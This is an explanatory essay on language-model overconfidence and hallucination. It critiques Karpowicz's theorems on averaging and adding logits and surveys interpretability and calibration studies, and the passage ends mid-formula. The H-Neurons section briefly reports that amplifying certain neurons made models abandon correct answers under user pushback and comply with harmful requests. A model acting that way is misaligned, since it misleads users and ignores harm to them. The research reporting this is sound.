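Averaged forecasts are too cautious, but forecasters can correct for this. Ranjan and Gneiting proposed passing the average through an adjustable curve fitted to past results, which can move its probabilities closer to 0 or 1. This makes the average more reliable when the original forecasts were calibrated.

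The attention heads and feedforward blocks of a standard language model don't produce probabilities to average, because the model applies the softmax over the vocabulary only once, to their summed logits. Karpowicz recognizes that the theorem's kind of average arises only in a design that directly averages the components' distributions. Linear attention, a less compute-intensive variant that removes the softmax inside each attention head, doesn't average distributions this way, because it keeps the final softmax over the vocabulary.

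Karpowicz also associates the theorem with mixture-of-experts models, but despite their name, these language models don't average probabilities either. The router combines the vectors from several feedforward blocks before the final softmax. The same objection applies to Karpowicz's claim that the gap reappears when a language model summarizes retrieved documents. The theorem would apply if a developer ran several complete models and averaged their next-word probabilities.

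Pretraining does lead to something like linear pooling, but across documents rather than components. The earlier blend of 0.7 and 0.3 for two conflicting dates is the average of the hundred documents. Each document gives only one date, so the blend is less certain than any of them.

Adding logits can have the opposite effect. In the Colosseum example, it raised the probability of "Italy" from 0.42 to 0.58, whereas averaging the two probabilities would have left it at 0.42.

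## Adding scores inside a transformer

Karpowicz's third theorem concerns logits that a model adds together before a single softmax, so it matches what a transformer does more closely than the other two theorems do.

### Sums of logits are products of probabilities

Softmax exponentiates each logit, and the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials. If two components contribute logits a_i and b_i to word i, then

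exp(a_i + b_i) = exp(a_i) × exp(b_i)

Running softmax on each component's logits separately would give each component its own probability distribution. The model's output is the product of these distributions, word by word, rescaled to add up to 1. In the Colosseum example, each set of logits alone gives "Italy" a probability of 0.42. One set gives "Rome" 0.42 and "Spain" 0.16, and the other gives "Rome" 0.16 and "Spain" 0.42. The products are about 0.178 for "Italy" and 0.066 for each of the others. Dividing by their sum gives 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, the same result as adding the logits and then applying softmax.

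Geoffrey Hinton introduced this way of combining distributions in 2002 as a "product of experts". Statisticians call the general form a logarithmic pool, which raises each distribution to a power, called its weight, before multiplying. Simply adding logits gives every component a weight of 1.

A product of distributions can be more confident than any of them, but an average can't. If two components each give rain a probability of 0.8, the products are 0.64 for rain and 0.04 for no rain, and dividing by their sum gives rain a probability of about 0.94. A product can also be less confident than its components. If one gives rain 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, the result is 0.5.

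### A gap that is always positive

Karpowicz calls each contributor to the logits a channel. A channel can be a single component, a group of components, or the vector the model looks up for the current token. The theorem requires at least two channels, at least two possible words, and finite logits from each channel that add up exactly to the model's final logits.

The account resembles the one for averaged forecasts. It charges each channel the log loss of its own distribution on the word that occurs, and credits the output with its own log loss. This time the charges have no weights, so each channel pays its full loss. Let l_c(y) be the logit that channel c gives to word y, and let Z_c be the sum of the exponentials of all its logits, which is the number softmax divides by. L(y) and Z are the same quantities for the output. Then

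loss of channel c = ln Z_c − l_c(y)

loss of the output = ln Z − L(y)

The channels' logits for y add up to L(y), so these terms cancel when we subtract the output's loss from the total of the channels' losses. What remains is the gap:

Γ = Σ_c ln Z_c − ln Z

If we draw one word at random from each channel's distribution, the probability that all the words match is Z divided by the product of the Z_c. The gap Γ is the negative logarithm of that probability. With finite logits, no channel is completely certain, so the draws can always differ. The probability is therefore below 1, and Γ is always positive. This holds even when the fact is uncontested and the channels agree.

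Karpowicz illustrates the theorem with a tiny transformer that has two attention heads, one feedforward block and a vocabulary of six tokens: "The", "quick", "brown", "fox", "dog" and a blank filler. Its input is "The quick brown". One head favors "fox" and the other favors "dog". The current token's own vector favors "brown", and the feedforward block makes small adjustments.

| Channel | Main effect on the logits | Probability of "fox" from this channel alone | ln Z |
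|---|---|---|---|
| Current token's vector | Adds 1 to "brown" | 0.130 | 2.044 |
| Head 1 | Adds 1.5 to "fox" | 0.473 | 2.249 |
| Head 2 | Adds 0.6 to "dog" | 0.147 | 1.920 |
| Feedforward block | Small changes to five words | 0.135 | 1.807 |
| Output | Sum of the four | 0.316 | 2.458 |

"Fox" has the highest probability at 31.6%, followed by "brown" at 26.5% and "dog" at 14.5%. The four channels' values of ln Z add up to 8.020, and subtracting the output's 2.458 gives a gap of 5.563, allowing for rounding. This gap means that four random draws, one from each channel, would all give the same word only about 0.4% of the time.

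"Fox" is the right answer, and the output gives it a lower probability than head 1 alone does. The gap Γ doesn't depend on which word occurs, so it would still be 5.563 if the next word were "dog", and it can't be used to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

### What the gap measures

Karpowicz splits the gap into two parts:

Γ = (m − 1) R(Π) + D

Here m is the number of channels and Π is the output distribution. R is its Rényi entropy of order 1/m, a measure of how widely the output spreads its probability. It is zero for a certain output and largest when every word is equally likely. Karpowicz calls the first part the floor, because it is the gap that would remain if all the channels had the same distribution. For any given output, it can be written as

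floor = m ln Σ_y Π_y^(1/m)

The second part, D, measures how much the channels' distributions disagree. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. In the fox example, the floor is 5.268 and D is 0.295, so about 95% of the gap does not come from the heads favoring different words.

The floor grows as the output becomes less certain, whereas a measure of excess confidence should shrink. With four channels and six words, the floor would be 2.88 if the output gave "fox" 99% and split the rest evenly, and would reach its maximum of 5.375 if the output gave every word the same probability.

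This is more extreme in large models. If all 3,904 attention heads in A.X K2 added zero to every logit, the output would be completely uncertain among the model's 163,840 tokens, yet the gap would be about 46,900, counting only the heads as channels.

D doesn't measure excess confidence either. The next table shows what happens when two channels forecast rain.

| Probabilities of rain | Output | Floor | D | Γ |
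|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 1.022 | 1.715 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.386 | 0 | 0.386 |

The gap is largest in the second row, where two confident channels cancel out and leave an output of 50%. It is smallest in the third, the only row where the output is more confident than both channels.

The gap also depends on how we divide the model into channels. If we count the two heads in the fox example as one channel, Γ falls from 5.563 to 3.726. If we count a component that adds nothing to any logit as an extra channel, Γ rises by 1.792. Neither change affects the output. Treating each attention head as a separate channel is also a choice, because the standard description of a transformer concatenates the heads' results and multiplies them by one matrix, which is the same arithmetic with a single contributor.

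Karpowicz acknowledges this, and points out that any measure that stays the same under such regrouping can depend only on the output's probabilities, so it can't compare the output with its parts. There is therefore no single amount by which a transformer's output is more confident than its components, unless there is a reason to prefer one way of dividing it up. Karpowicz limits claims about Γ to the small model in the example, and describes the accounting rule as a diagnostic that the architecture doesn't impose.

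In real models, the normalization before the final matrix also makes it hard to meet the requirement that the logits add up exactly. The versions of GPT-2 that Baroni and colleagues retrained without normalization come much closer to meeting it, and the largest has 1.5 billion parameters. Someone could calculate Γ for those models, but the result would still depend on the choice of channels.

### Counting the same evidence twice

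The last row of the table shows a better reason to worry that adding logits causes overconfidence. A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying the odds from two such forecasts gives 16 to 1, or a probability of about 0.94. This is correct if rain and no rain were equally likely initially and the two channels have independent evidence. If both channels rely on the same evidence, the model has counted it twice, and the probability should still be 0.8.

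The error grows quickly with the number of channels. Three channels that repeat the same 4-to-1 evidence produce odds of 64 to 1, a probability of 0.985, and ten produce odds of more than a million to one.

Multiplying is still correct in some cases where averaging fails. If Ann and Ben each forecast a 90% chance of rain from independent instruments, multiplying their forecasts correctly gives odds of 81 to 1, or about 99%, while averaging gives only 90%. If they had read the same instrument, 90% would be correct and multiplying would overstate the chance of rain.

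D is zero whether the evidence is independent or shared, because the two channels' distributions are identical. The whole gap is 0.386 either way. No formula based only on the channels' distributions could distinguish the two cases, since the distributions are the same in both. Detecting the double count requires knowing where the forecasts came from or how often they were right.

Background knowledge can cause the same problem. Suppose it rains on 80% of days and neither channel has any other information about tomorrow. Each gives rain a probability of 0.8, and their normalized product is again 0.94. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, derive a correction that divides the product by the shared starting probabilities once for every channel after the first. In odds, that gives 4 × 4 / 4 = 4, or a probability of 0.8. For a language model, the background might include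 how common each word is.

Another remedy is to use weights that add up to 1. With two channels, each gets a weight of one half, so the pooled odds are the square root of 4 × 4, which is 4, or a probability of 0.8. Neyman and Roughgarden describe this as averaging the experts' evidence, since it takes the mean of their log odds, whereas adding logits with weights of 1 takes the total.

The formal argument for such weights relies on a condition called external Bayesianity. When everyone receives the same new evidence, updating the forecasts and then pooling them should give the same result as pooling first and then updating. Suppose Ann and Ben both start at 50% and then read the same report, which favors rain by 4 to 1. If they pool first, they get 50%, and the report raises it to 80%. If they update first, each reaches 80%, and multiplying their odds gives 94%. With weights of one half,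 both orders give 80%.

The proof takes one line. If L is the evidence and P_1 and P_2 are the forecasts before it arrives, then updating first and pooling with weights w_1 and w_2 gives

(P_1 L)^w_1 × (P_2 L)^w_2 = P_1^w_1 × P_2^w_2 × L^(w_1 + w_2)

before rescaling. The evidence counts exactly once if the weights add up to 1. With m channels that each have a weight of 1, it counts m times. There is also a converse, which *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) credits to earlier work by Genest. If the pooled probability of each outcome depends, before rescaling, only on that outcome and the probabilities the forecasters gave it, then a logarithmic pool whose weights sum to 1 is the only rule that meets the condition.

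Karpowicz cites external Bayesianity in support of adding logits, but acknowledges that this property justifies only the logarithmic form, not the weights of 1. With those weights, a factor shared by every channel would be counted once per channel.

Weights that sum to 1 have the opposite fault when the evidence is private. Dietrich and List imagine climate experts who each start with a much lower probability for an event and raise it to 0.9 based on separate information. The group has more evidence than any member, so its probability should be above 0.9, but weights that sum to 1 would leave it at 0.9. For such cases, they propose a different condition. If one member learns something privately before the group pools its forecasts, the result should be the same as if the whole group had learned it afterwards. They prove that only multiplying the forecasts, with a fixed correction for background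 knowledge, satisfies this condition.

So no fixed set of weights suits both shared and private evidence. Dietrich and List note that when some members share evidence and others don't, neither rule is justified and the group needs a more complicated one.

According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), no method of pooling forecasts can at once satisfy external Bayesianity, keep a forecast that everyone shares, and make the pooled probability of each event depend only on the forecasts for that event. Dietrich and List argue that the last property is hard to justify if the aim is to make good use of evidence. A forecaster may lose little by giving it up, so the impossibility result need not make anyone's forecasts worse.

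### Whether training corrects the double count

A transformer adds its components' contributions with fixed weights of 1, but training sets the size of each contribution. Suppose two heads carry the same 4-to-1 evidence for a word over its only rival. If each head raises the word's logit by 1.386, the model gives the word a probability of 0.94, because it counts the evidence twice. If each raises the logit by 0.693, the probability is 0.8, which is correct because each head supplies half of the evidence.

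Log loss is lowest on average when the probability the model gives a word matches how often that word is right. Training therefore favors scores of the correct size and discourages both double counting and excessive caution.

If two heads sometimes share evidence and sometimes don't, fixed sizes for their contributions can't be right for every prompt. But later components receive the outputs of earlier ones and can adjust for them. Some neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is. The model relies on these frequencies when it is very uncertain. Such neurons could correct for background knowledge that several components each included, much as Dietrich and List's formula does.

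The neurons that control confidence through normalization may also provide a means of correction. Baroni and colleagues confirmed that these neurons stop working when normalization is removed. Their largest retrained model also did much worse on very few passages, apparently because it was highly overconfident. However, those passages contained tokens missing from the text used for retraining, so the neurons' failure may not be the cause.

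Experiments are needed to show whether these corrections are good enough. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why pretraining should produce calibrated answers. If a model is right on only 60% of the questions where it is 70% confident, it could reduce its loss by lowering its confidence on all of them. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They assume that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn, an assumption that is plausible but unproved for real models.

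To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. They took the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations on mathematics and factual questions. Nearly all the base models, including some with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many of the models with further training were overconfident.

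One comparison covered three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and a version trained to imitate example answers were both fairly well calibrated. Calibration was much worse in the third version, which had also been trained on preferences between pairs of answers. That training doesn't use a proper scoring rule. All three versions add logits in the same way, so the addition can't explain the difference.

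Base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step about mathematics. On school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of their sampled answers. The researchers had expected reasoning to disrupt calibration, because a model can't easily predict its own answer before working through the problem. Underconfidence in the same models would be hard to explain if adding logits always produced excess confidence.

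*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured calibration directly from the probabilities of answer tokens, using six open models and multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The table shows the average difference between confidence and accuracy, where zero means perfect calibration. The last two columns use the same weights but different prompts, one of them in the chat format that assistants normally use.

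| Model | Base model | After further training | With chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Further training made every model more accurate but less well calibrated. It raised the calibration error by about 13 percentage points on average, and the chat format added almost 3 more. One possible cause, from earlier work that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues discuss, is that the scoring systems used in this training often favor confident answers, whether or not they are correct.

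The models were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's, even when the evidence for it was the same. The average difference was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence.

Base models are well calibrated by some measures but not others. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked them to state their confidence as a percentage, the models' calibration errors ranged from 0.17 to 0.52. The good results apply to the probabilities with which a base model produces its answers, which are what the theorem concerns.

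A well-calibrated model could still double count evidence on some questions if it gives evidence too little weight on others, because calibration is averaged over many questions. A direct test needs cases where the correct probability is known. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) constructed such cases for evidence supplied in a prompt.

In their test, two sources each made three reports about a hidden fact, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. The researchers varied how much the reports from one source depended on each other, and told the models the relevant figures. If the fact is equally likely to be true or false and all six reports say it is true, the correct probability that it is true is about 98% when the reports err independently, but only 78% when each source repeats itself.

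Shao and colleagues gave 2,976 of these problems to four recent models, with and without an instruction to count each source once. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, which raised their average squared error by 0.044. That is almost exactly the error of the rule itself, so their answers without the instruction were nearly perfect.

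Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction when the reports were independent. But when each source repeated itself, the instruction reduced its average squared error by 0.030. Its original answers must therefore have typically been off by at least 17 percentage points (the square root of 0.030), as one would expect if it treated some repeated reports as new evidence. These models were combining statements in a prompt, so the results don't show whether their internal components count evidence twice. But models can differ greatly in how well they handle repeated evidence, even when they have all the information they need.

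## What studies of model internals show about competing components

Karpowicz illustrates the theorems with small worked examples but leaves experiments on real models to later work. Karpowicz also cautions that knowledge can be spread across a model's components without the components conflicting or competing over the same facts. Other researchers have measured what the components do when a model hallucinates.

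Models give some false answers because they lack a fact, and others because other components outweigh the ones that supply it. Karpowicz recounts that Yu and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2024, tracing some false answers to lower feedforward blocks that held too little information about the subject and others to upper attention heads that failed to select the right attribute. Changing how a model combines its components could correct only the selection failures.

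### Recognizing a name without knowing the answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied what makes Claude 3.5 Haiku answer a question or decline it. They worked with features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that researchers label by the text that triggers them. For each answer, they graphed how the features strengthen or suppress one another and affect the next token.

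Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologized and said it couldn't find a record of a sports figure with that name. Features related to sports raised the scores of sports, but "can't answer" features raised the score of an apology by more. The "can't answer" features seem to be active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant. When the same question was asked about Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppressed them, and the model answered "Basketball".

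To test this account, the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin. The model then named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess, although its weights were the same and it had learned nothing about Batkin. When they weakened those features on the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave a reply such as "Hypothetical" instead of naming a sport.

The same mechanism seems to explain an error that occurred without intervention. The researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The features were inactive for a less familiar author, Josh Batson, and the model replied that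 it couldn't confidently name a paper.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found related signals in other models (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). By strengthening or weakening these signals, a technique called steering, they could make a chat model refuse questions about people and things it knew, or invent details about ones it didn't. The signals also disrupted attention heads that normally carry facts about the subject to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a later replication on a small Google model, reports that steering works even when the model's stored fact is wrong. In Arabic, for example, the model confidently associates the Eiffel Tower with Dubai. The mechanism therefore seems to affect whether a model gives an answer, regardless of whether that answer is true.

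These experiments show that components promote different outputs, and that changing their balance can produce or prevent a fabrication. The competition is between guessing and declining, and the assistant's default is to decline. This differs from the conflict in the auction theorem, whose simplest case requires a relevant fact that all the components hold. None of Claude's components appears to hold the fact of which sport Batkin plays.

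The account is also incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues had to set the features far outside their normal levels to get interesting effects. Strengthening the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline to answer the question about Jordan, which suggests other parts of the model contribute to the outcome.

Another of their examples is closer to the simple addition of scores. The model had to join the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block". Separate groups of features handled different letters and raised the scores of matching outputs, but no part of the model seemed to represent the whole word before it appeared. The model usually wrote "BOMB", but it had roughly a 10% chance of writing something like "BOMBO" or "BOMH". This may be because the features for the final B didn't raise the score of "BOMB". Each group handled its own piece of the answer, so the pieces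 were uncontested in Karpowicz's sense, but combining them still sometimes failed.

### Stored knowledge against supplied text

Components can conflict more directly when a user or a search system gives the model a document that disagrees with what it learned in training. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) studied answers that an accurate and relevant document doesn't support, so a hallucination in their study could still be true. They analyzed Llama-2-7B-chat, an older open model from Meta, using responses in which people had marked the hallucinations.

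Attention heads can copy information from the document, while feedforward blocks supply much of what the model learned in training. For each head, the researchers selected the 10% of document tokens that received the most attention and measured how closely their final vectors resembled the vector of the generated token. For each feedforward block, they converted the running sum into next-word probabilities before and after the block and measured how much those probabilities changed.

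Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had higher scores on truthful responses than on hallucinated ones. The later feedforward blocks changed the probabilities more when the model hallucinated. Sun and colleagues conclude that these blocks add too much stored knowledge while the model uses the document too little.

The scores are weaker evidence for this explanation than they seem. A head's score depends on the word the whole model produced, so a word that departs from the document may lower the scores of nearly all the heads, including those that attended to the right sentence. The researchers also found that the model more often lost the information its heads had collected than failed to attend to it. The score for a feedforward block measures how much the block changed the probabilities, not whether it favored a particular rival answer.

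Interventions provide better evidence. The researchers disturbed the attention of heads that tend to copy text and amplified the later feedforward blocks. This affected the model's loss on truthful responses much more than doing the same to other heads and blocks.

The researchers then tried the opposite adjustment to reduce hallucination. Whenever a word seemed likely to be a hallucination, they multiplied the copying heads' outputs by a number above 1 and the later feedforward blocks' outputs by a number below 1. This left the weights unchanged, so the model had the same stored knowledge and document. GPT-4o compared the answers with and without the adjustment, and its ratings indicated somewhat less hallucination across three Llama models. At least some unsupported answers therefore seem to depend on how the model combines its components' outputs.

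This is still a different conflict from contested knowledge, because the document supports one answer and the stored knowledge may support another. Llama-2's copying heads used the document better, and its later feedforward blocks added less, when its stored knowledge already included the right answer and it responded truthfully than when it lacked the answer and hallucinated. The two groups differed in truthfulness as well as stored knowledge, so the comparison doesn't show that having the answer stored caused the difference.

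Researchers have found similar conflicts in models that describe pictures, where hallucination means mentioning an object that isn't there. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes components that promote such objects from components that tie the answer to the picture. The first group had 30 components in LLaVA, an open model. Scaling down this group's outputs reduced hallucination in every model tested.

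In *Where Hallucinations Live* (2026), researchers disabled a targeted part of a model one layer at a time and tested the model on questions about which objects a picture contains. Disabling that part at layers 0 and 1 improved the results by 4.23 and 11.60 points. At layers 2 and 4 it reduced accuracy by 10.67 and 4.47 points, and at layers 8 and 16 it had no effect. Missing knowledge alone can't explain the improvements, because disabling part of a model doesn't teach it anything. But on questions that require a single-token choice, adjusting the final logits could work as well or better, so some of the gain may come from correcting a general bias toward one answer.

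### Common facts that crowd out rarer ones

Stored facts can also interfere with each other, so true facts can produce a false answer. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that answers "Kim Jong Un" when asked about a famous singer in North Korea. His association with North Korea is so strong that the word "singer" has too little effect. The researchers call this knowledge overshadowing.

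The researchers trained models from scratch on artificial statements with controlled content. The statements came in pairs of patterns that shared some words, like "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day". Overshadowing would make a model complete "Happy Groundhog" with "Year". The researchers varied the size of the model, how much of the prompt the two patterns shared, and how often the common pattern appeared, from 2 to 100 times as often as the rarer one.

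They measured the relative hallucination rate:

R = P(common answer | rarer prompt) / P(common answer | common prompt)

This rate rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each of the three quantities. For popularity, the formula is

R = α log(P / P_c)

where P is the ratio between the frequencies of the two patterns, and α and P_c are constants. Going from 2:1 to 10:1 therefore increases the rate by as much as going from 10:1 to 50:1. Larger models overshadowed rarer facts more. When the researchers used these formulas to predict hallucination rates in models they had fine-tuned on other tasks, the average relative error was 8%.

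A false answer in these experiments doesn't prove that the rarer fact was present but was overridden, since the model might never have learned it properly. The researchers' remedy, CoDA, helps separate the two possibilities. It runs the model with the full prompt and again with a neglected word hidden, then subtracts the second set of log probabilities from the first, which favors answers that depend on the neglected word.

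When asked for a famous African researcher in machine learning, a Qwen model answered Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. Suppose the full prompt gives Bengio a probability of 0.4 and an African researcher 0.2, and hiding the word "African" raises Bengio's to 0.5 and lowers the African researcher's to 0.05. Dividing each probability under the full prompt by the one with "African" hidden gives 0.8 for Bengio and 4 for the African researcher, who now ranks first.

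The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the expected one on three tasks, first with ordinary decoding and then with CoDA.

| Task | Llama-2-7B, ordinary | Llama-2-7B, CoDA | Mistral-7B, ordinary | Mistral-7B, CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial facts | 20.8 | 46.8 | 21.6 | 49.5 |
| Passages with a substituted name | 8.5 | 26.8 | 12.6 | 27.7 |
| Proverbs with a changed ending | 28.8 | 41.9 | 31.3 | 42.5 |

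The weights were the same in both conditions, so the models must already have had enough information to give many of the answers they initially missed. They still missed more than half in every row. Those errors could come from facts the models hadn't learned or from competition that CoDA didn't correct. In the second row, the expected answer is the substituted name, so the improvement shows that answers agreed with the passage more often, not that they were more often true.

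A model can also give too little weight to information in the prompt. GPT-4o gave a 0% chance that a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box would be alive when someone opened it. When researchers used a longer description of the box and its contents, it answered 50%, although they still specified that the cat was dead.

In overshadowing, a strong association can override a weaker one, but this doesn't require every component to hold the same fact. It isn't clear which components are involved, because Zhang and colleagues measured the models' outputs and left their internal representations to future work. CoDA changes the final answer by combining two runs of the whole model, so its success doesn't show whether particular heads or blocks compete inside the model.

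### Neurons that favor an answer over a refusal

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for individual neurons associated with false answers. They asked a model each trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered incorrectly without declining. They measured how much each feedforward neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model wrote the answer. They then used a simple classifier to select the neurons that best predicted a false answer.

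In each of six models, a classifier using fewer than one in a thousand neurons predicted false answers with some success. For Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters, the classifier was right 81% of the time on trivia, compared with 61% for a classifier using the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

The researchers tested what the selected neurons do by multiplying the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3. More activity generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading passages, abandon correct answers when a user objected, and comply with harmful requests. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote compliance in general and don't simply store false facts. This resembles the account of Claude, in which the model fabricates an answer when its tendency to respond is stronger than its tendency to decline.

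In some models, compliance fell at intermediate levels before rising again, and the researchers concluded that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons wouldn't control hallucination well enough. The same neurons also predicted false answers in the base models, so later training didn't create them.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in two 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. They could again predict false answers from a few neurons. But when they switched off nine of these neurons in the standard version, its accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%.

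Switching off "hallucination neurons" lowered the model's measured accuracy, but the scoring counted refusals as wrong answers. If the neurons promote compliance, suppressing them could replace some correct answers and some fabrications with refusals, and only the loss of correct answers would affect accuracy. We would need separate counts of false answers and refusals to know whether the model fabricated less.

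Cavus and colleagues also found that 19 of the 22 neurons they selected across three sets of questions were strongly correlated with neurons they hadn't selected. Repeating the selection on slightly different samples gave different lists. Many neurons apparently carry similar information, and the method picks a few of them. This is a problem for the auction model because a theorem about bidders requires a definite list of them, which these experiments don't provide.

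### Correct answers that models don't give

The strongest evidence that models hold facts they fail to express comes from comparing how they score answers with what they generate. In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman and colleagues had models score possible answers to factual questions. In some cases, a model ranked the correct answer above every incorrect candidate but didn't produce it in 1,000 attempts, which is hard to explain by missing knowledge.

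The researchers compare this to understanding a word but being unable to retrieve it when speaking. When a model scores a candidate, however, it is given the answer, which may activate information that was inactive when it had only the question. So the result doesn't show that some components promoted the right answer during those 1,000 attempts and that others outweighed them.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) applies a behavioral test that also works on frontier models whose internals are closed to outside researchers. In this test, a model has encoded a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one context that primes it. The model knows the fact if it answers correctly however the question is phrased, and also when the question is reversed. By these measures, the main limit on factual accuracy is recall.

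The definitions make some gap between encoding and knowledge likely. A fact counts as encoded after one successful response, which could be an educated guess, but one awkward phrasing can keep it from counting as known. Even so, the result suggests that better recall could prevent many errors without teaching the models new facts.

### A direct test of contested knowledge

None of these experiments measures whether all the relevant components hold the same fact. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026), a study of a model that answers questions about sound recordings, suggests that the model's layers at least overlap in what they hold. In a case study of one recording, researchers deleted the layers one at a time. Deleting either of the first two layers stopped the model from identifying the event in the recording, and deleting the last prevented a valid answer, but no single deletion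 stopped the correct answer from emerging inside the model.

If several layers carry copies of an answer, the model can lose one copy and still respond correctly. So when deleting a single layer makes no difference, that test can't show whether the layer carried a spare copy or nothing relevant.

The researchers also examined 73 recordings that the model interpreted correctly from the audio but got wrong from its own written caption alone, which had left out the decisive detail. A plausible but wrong interpretation usually became dominant at about the depth where correct answers first emerge, and later layers didn't revise it. These errors began with missing information, and there was little sign that a right answer had been displaced in the later layers.

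A direct test would have components reveal or withhold a fact in every possible combination. For two components, Karpowicz defines their interaction as

Ω(both reveal) − Ω(only the first reveals) − Ω(only the second reveals) + Ω(neither reveals)

For n components, Ω equals n − 1 times the best answer's total score, minus that answer's error cost. The best answer can change with what the components reveal. The knowledge is contested if the interaction is nonzero for some choice of what they reveal and withhold. In that case, a mechanism that always picks the best answer can't keep every component honest with transfers that sum to zero.

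In the simplest model, suppose both components hold the same fact, and Ω rises by c whether one or both reveal it. The interaction is then c − c − c + 0 = −c, and the fact is contested. If they hold different facts that each add c, the interaction is 2c − c − c + 0 = 0, and neither fact is contested.

To try this on a real model, researchers would first need questions whose answers the model has stored. They could select these with the method in *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), which gives the model only the first token of the correct answer and checks whether it can complete the rest. As a control, the method also gives the model incorrect first tokens that fit the same type of answer and were equally likely beforehand.

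The researchers could then choose a few heads or feedforward blocks that can each raise the correct answer's score without the others. To block a component's information, they could replace its output with its average output on unrelated questions. Testing every combination of n components would take 2^n runs per question, so ten components would need 1,024 runs, and a group of 30 like the one in LLaVA would need more than a billion.

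Calculating Ω would be harder than running the model. It requires a value for each component, and none of these studies measured anything like that. Researchers would have to fix the values and the list of permitted answers in advance. Both choices matter, because they determine which answer is best and therefore the size of Ω. The choice of components matters too, because one that has no effect on the answer can absorb any imbalance in the transfers.

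A nonzero interaction would show only that the transfers can't balance. To connect the theorem with fabrication, researchers would have to compare contested questions with questions the model knows equally well but whose facts are divided among its components. If contested knowledge causes hallucination, the model should give more false or unsupported answers to the contested questions. It seems at least as likely that it would give fewer. In the Colosseum example, "Italy" ranked first because several groups of heads supported it, and the audio model's answer remained available when one of its overlapping layers was missing.

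## Why training on many documents forces some errors

Every collection of training documents leaves out most facts about the world, and a model can't recall a birthday that isn't in its documents. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derived a minimum error rate from this observation. They count false statements as hallucinations and assume that the training documents contain no errors.

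The bound covers arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. One example is a sentence about what a woman named Alexa Wilkins had for lunch last Tuesday, where she ate it and why. By contrast, a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers and use it to judge an inequality that appears in no document, so there is no statistical reason for it to get such facts wrong.

### Counting the facts that appear once

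The bound requires an estimate of how much the documents leave out, which nobody can count directly. Alan Turing devised a method for estimating it, and I. J. Good published the method in 1953.

Suppose half of all documents that give a birthday are about Einstein, and the other half are about fifty lesser-known people, each with 1% of the total. If we draw 100 of these documents at random, on average about 18 of the fifty people won't appear. Together they account for about 18% of all birthday documents, so the next document has about an 18% chance of being about someone new.

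About 18 other people will appear exactly once, so their documents make up about 18% of the 100. Someone with only these documents couldn't count the missing people, but counting those who appear once would give almost the same figure.

The two figures match because each document in the pile can be compared with the other 99. A document is called a singleton if none of the others mentions the same person, so it would be new to a pile of those 99. The share of singletons therefore measures how often a document from this source is new to a pile of 99, and the rate should be about the same for a pile of 100.

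Suppose a model learns from the 100 documents and then produces birthday statements. If it is calibrated, it will mention different people roughly as often as real documents do, so about 18% of its statements will be about the missing people. It may have learned their names elsewhere, but it has no information about their birthdays and will guess right only once in 365 attempts. About 18% of its birthday statements will therefore be false.

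The model can make these errors even if it has memorized the birthday of every person who appears once in the training data. The number of such people only indicates how many other facts are missing from the data.

### The bound and its conditions

Kalai and Vempala prove that, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ S − M − 300 × F/H − 7/√n

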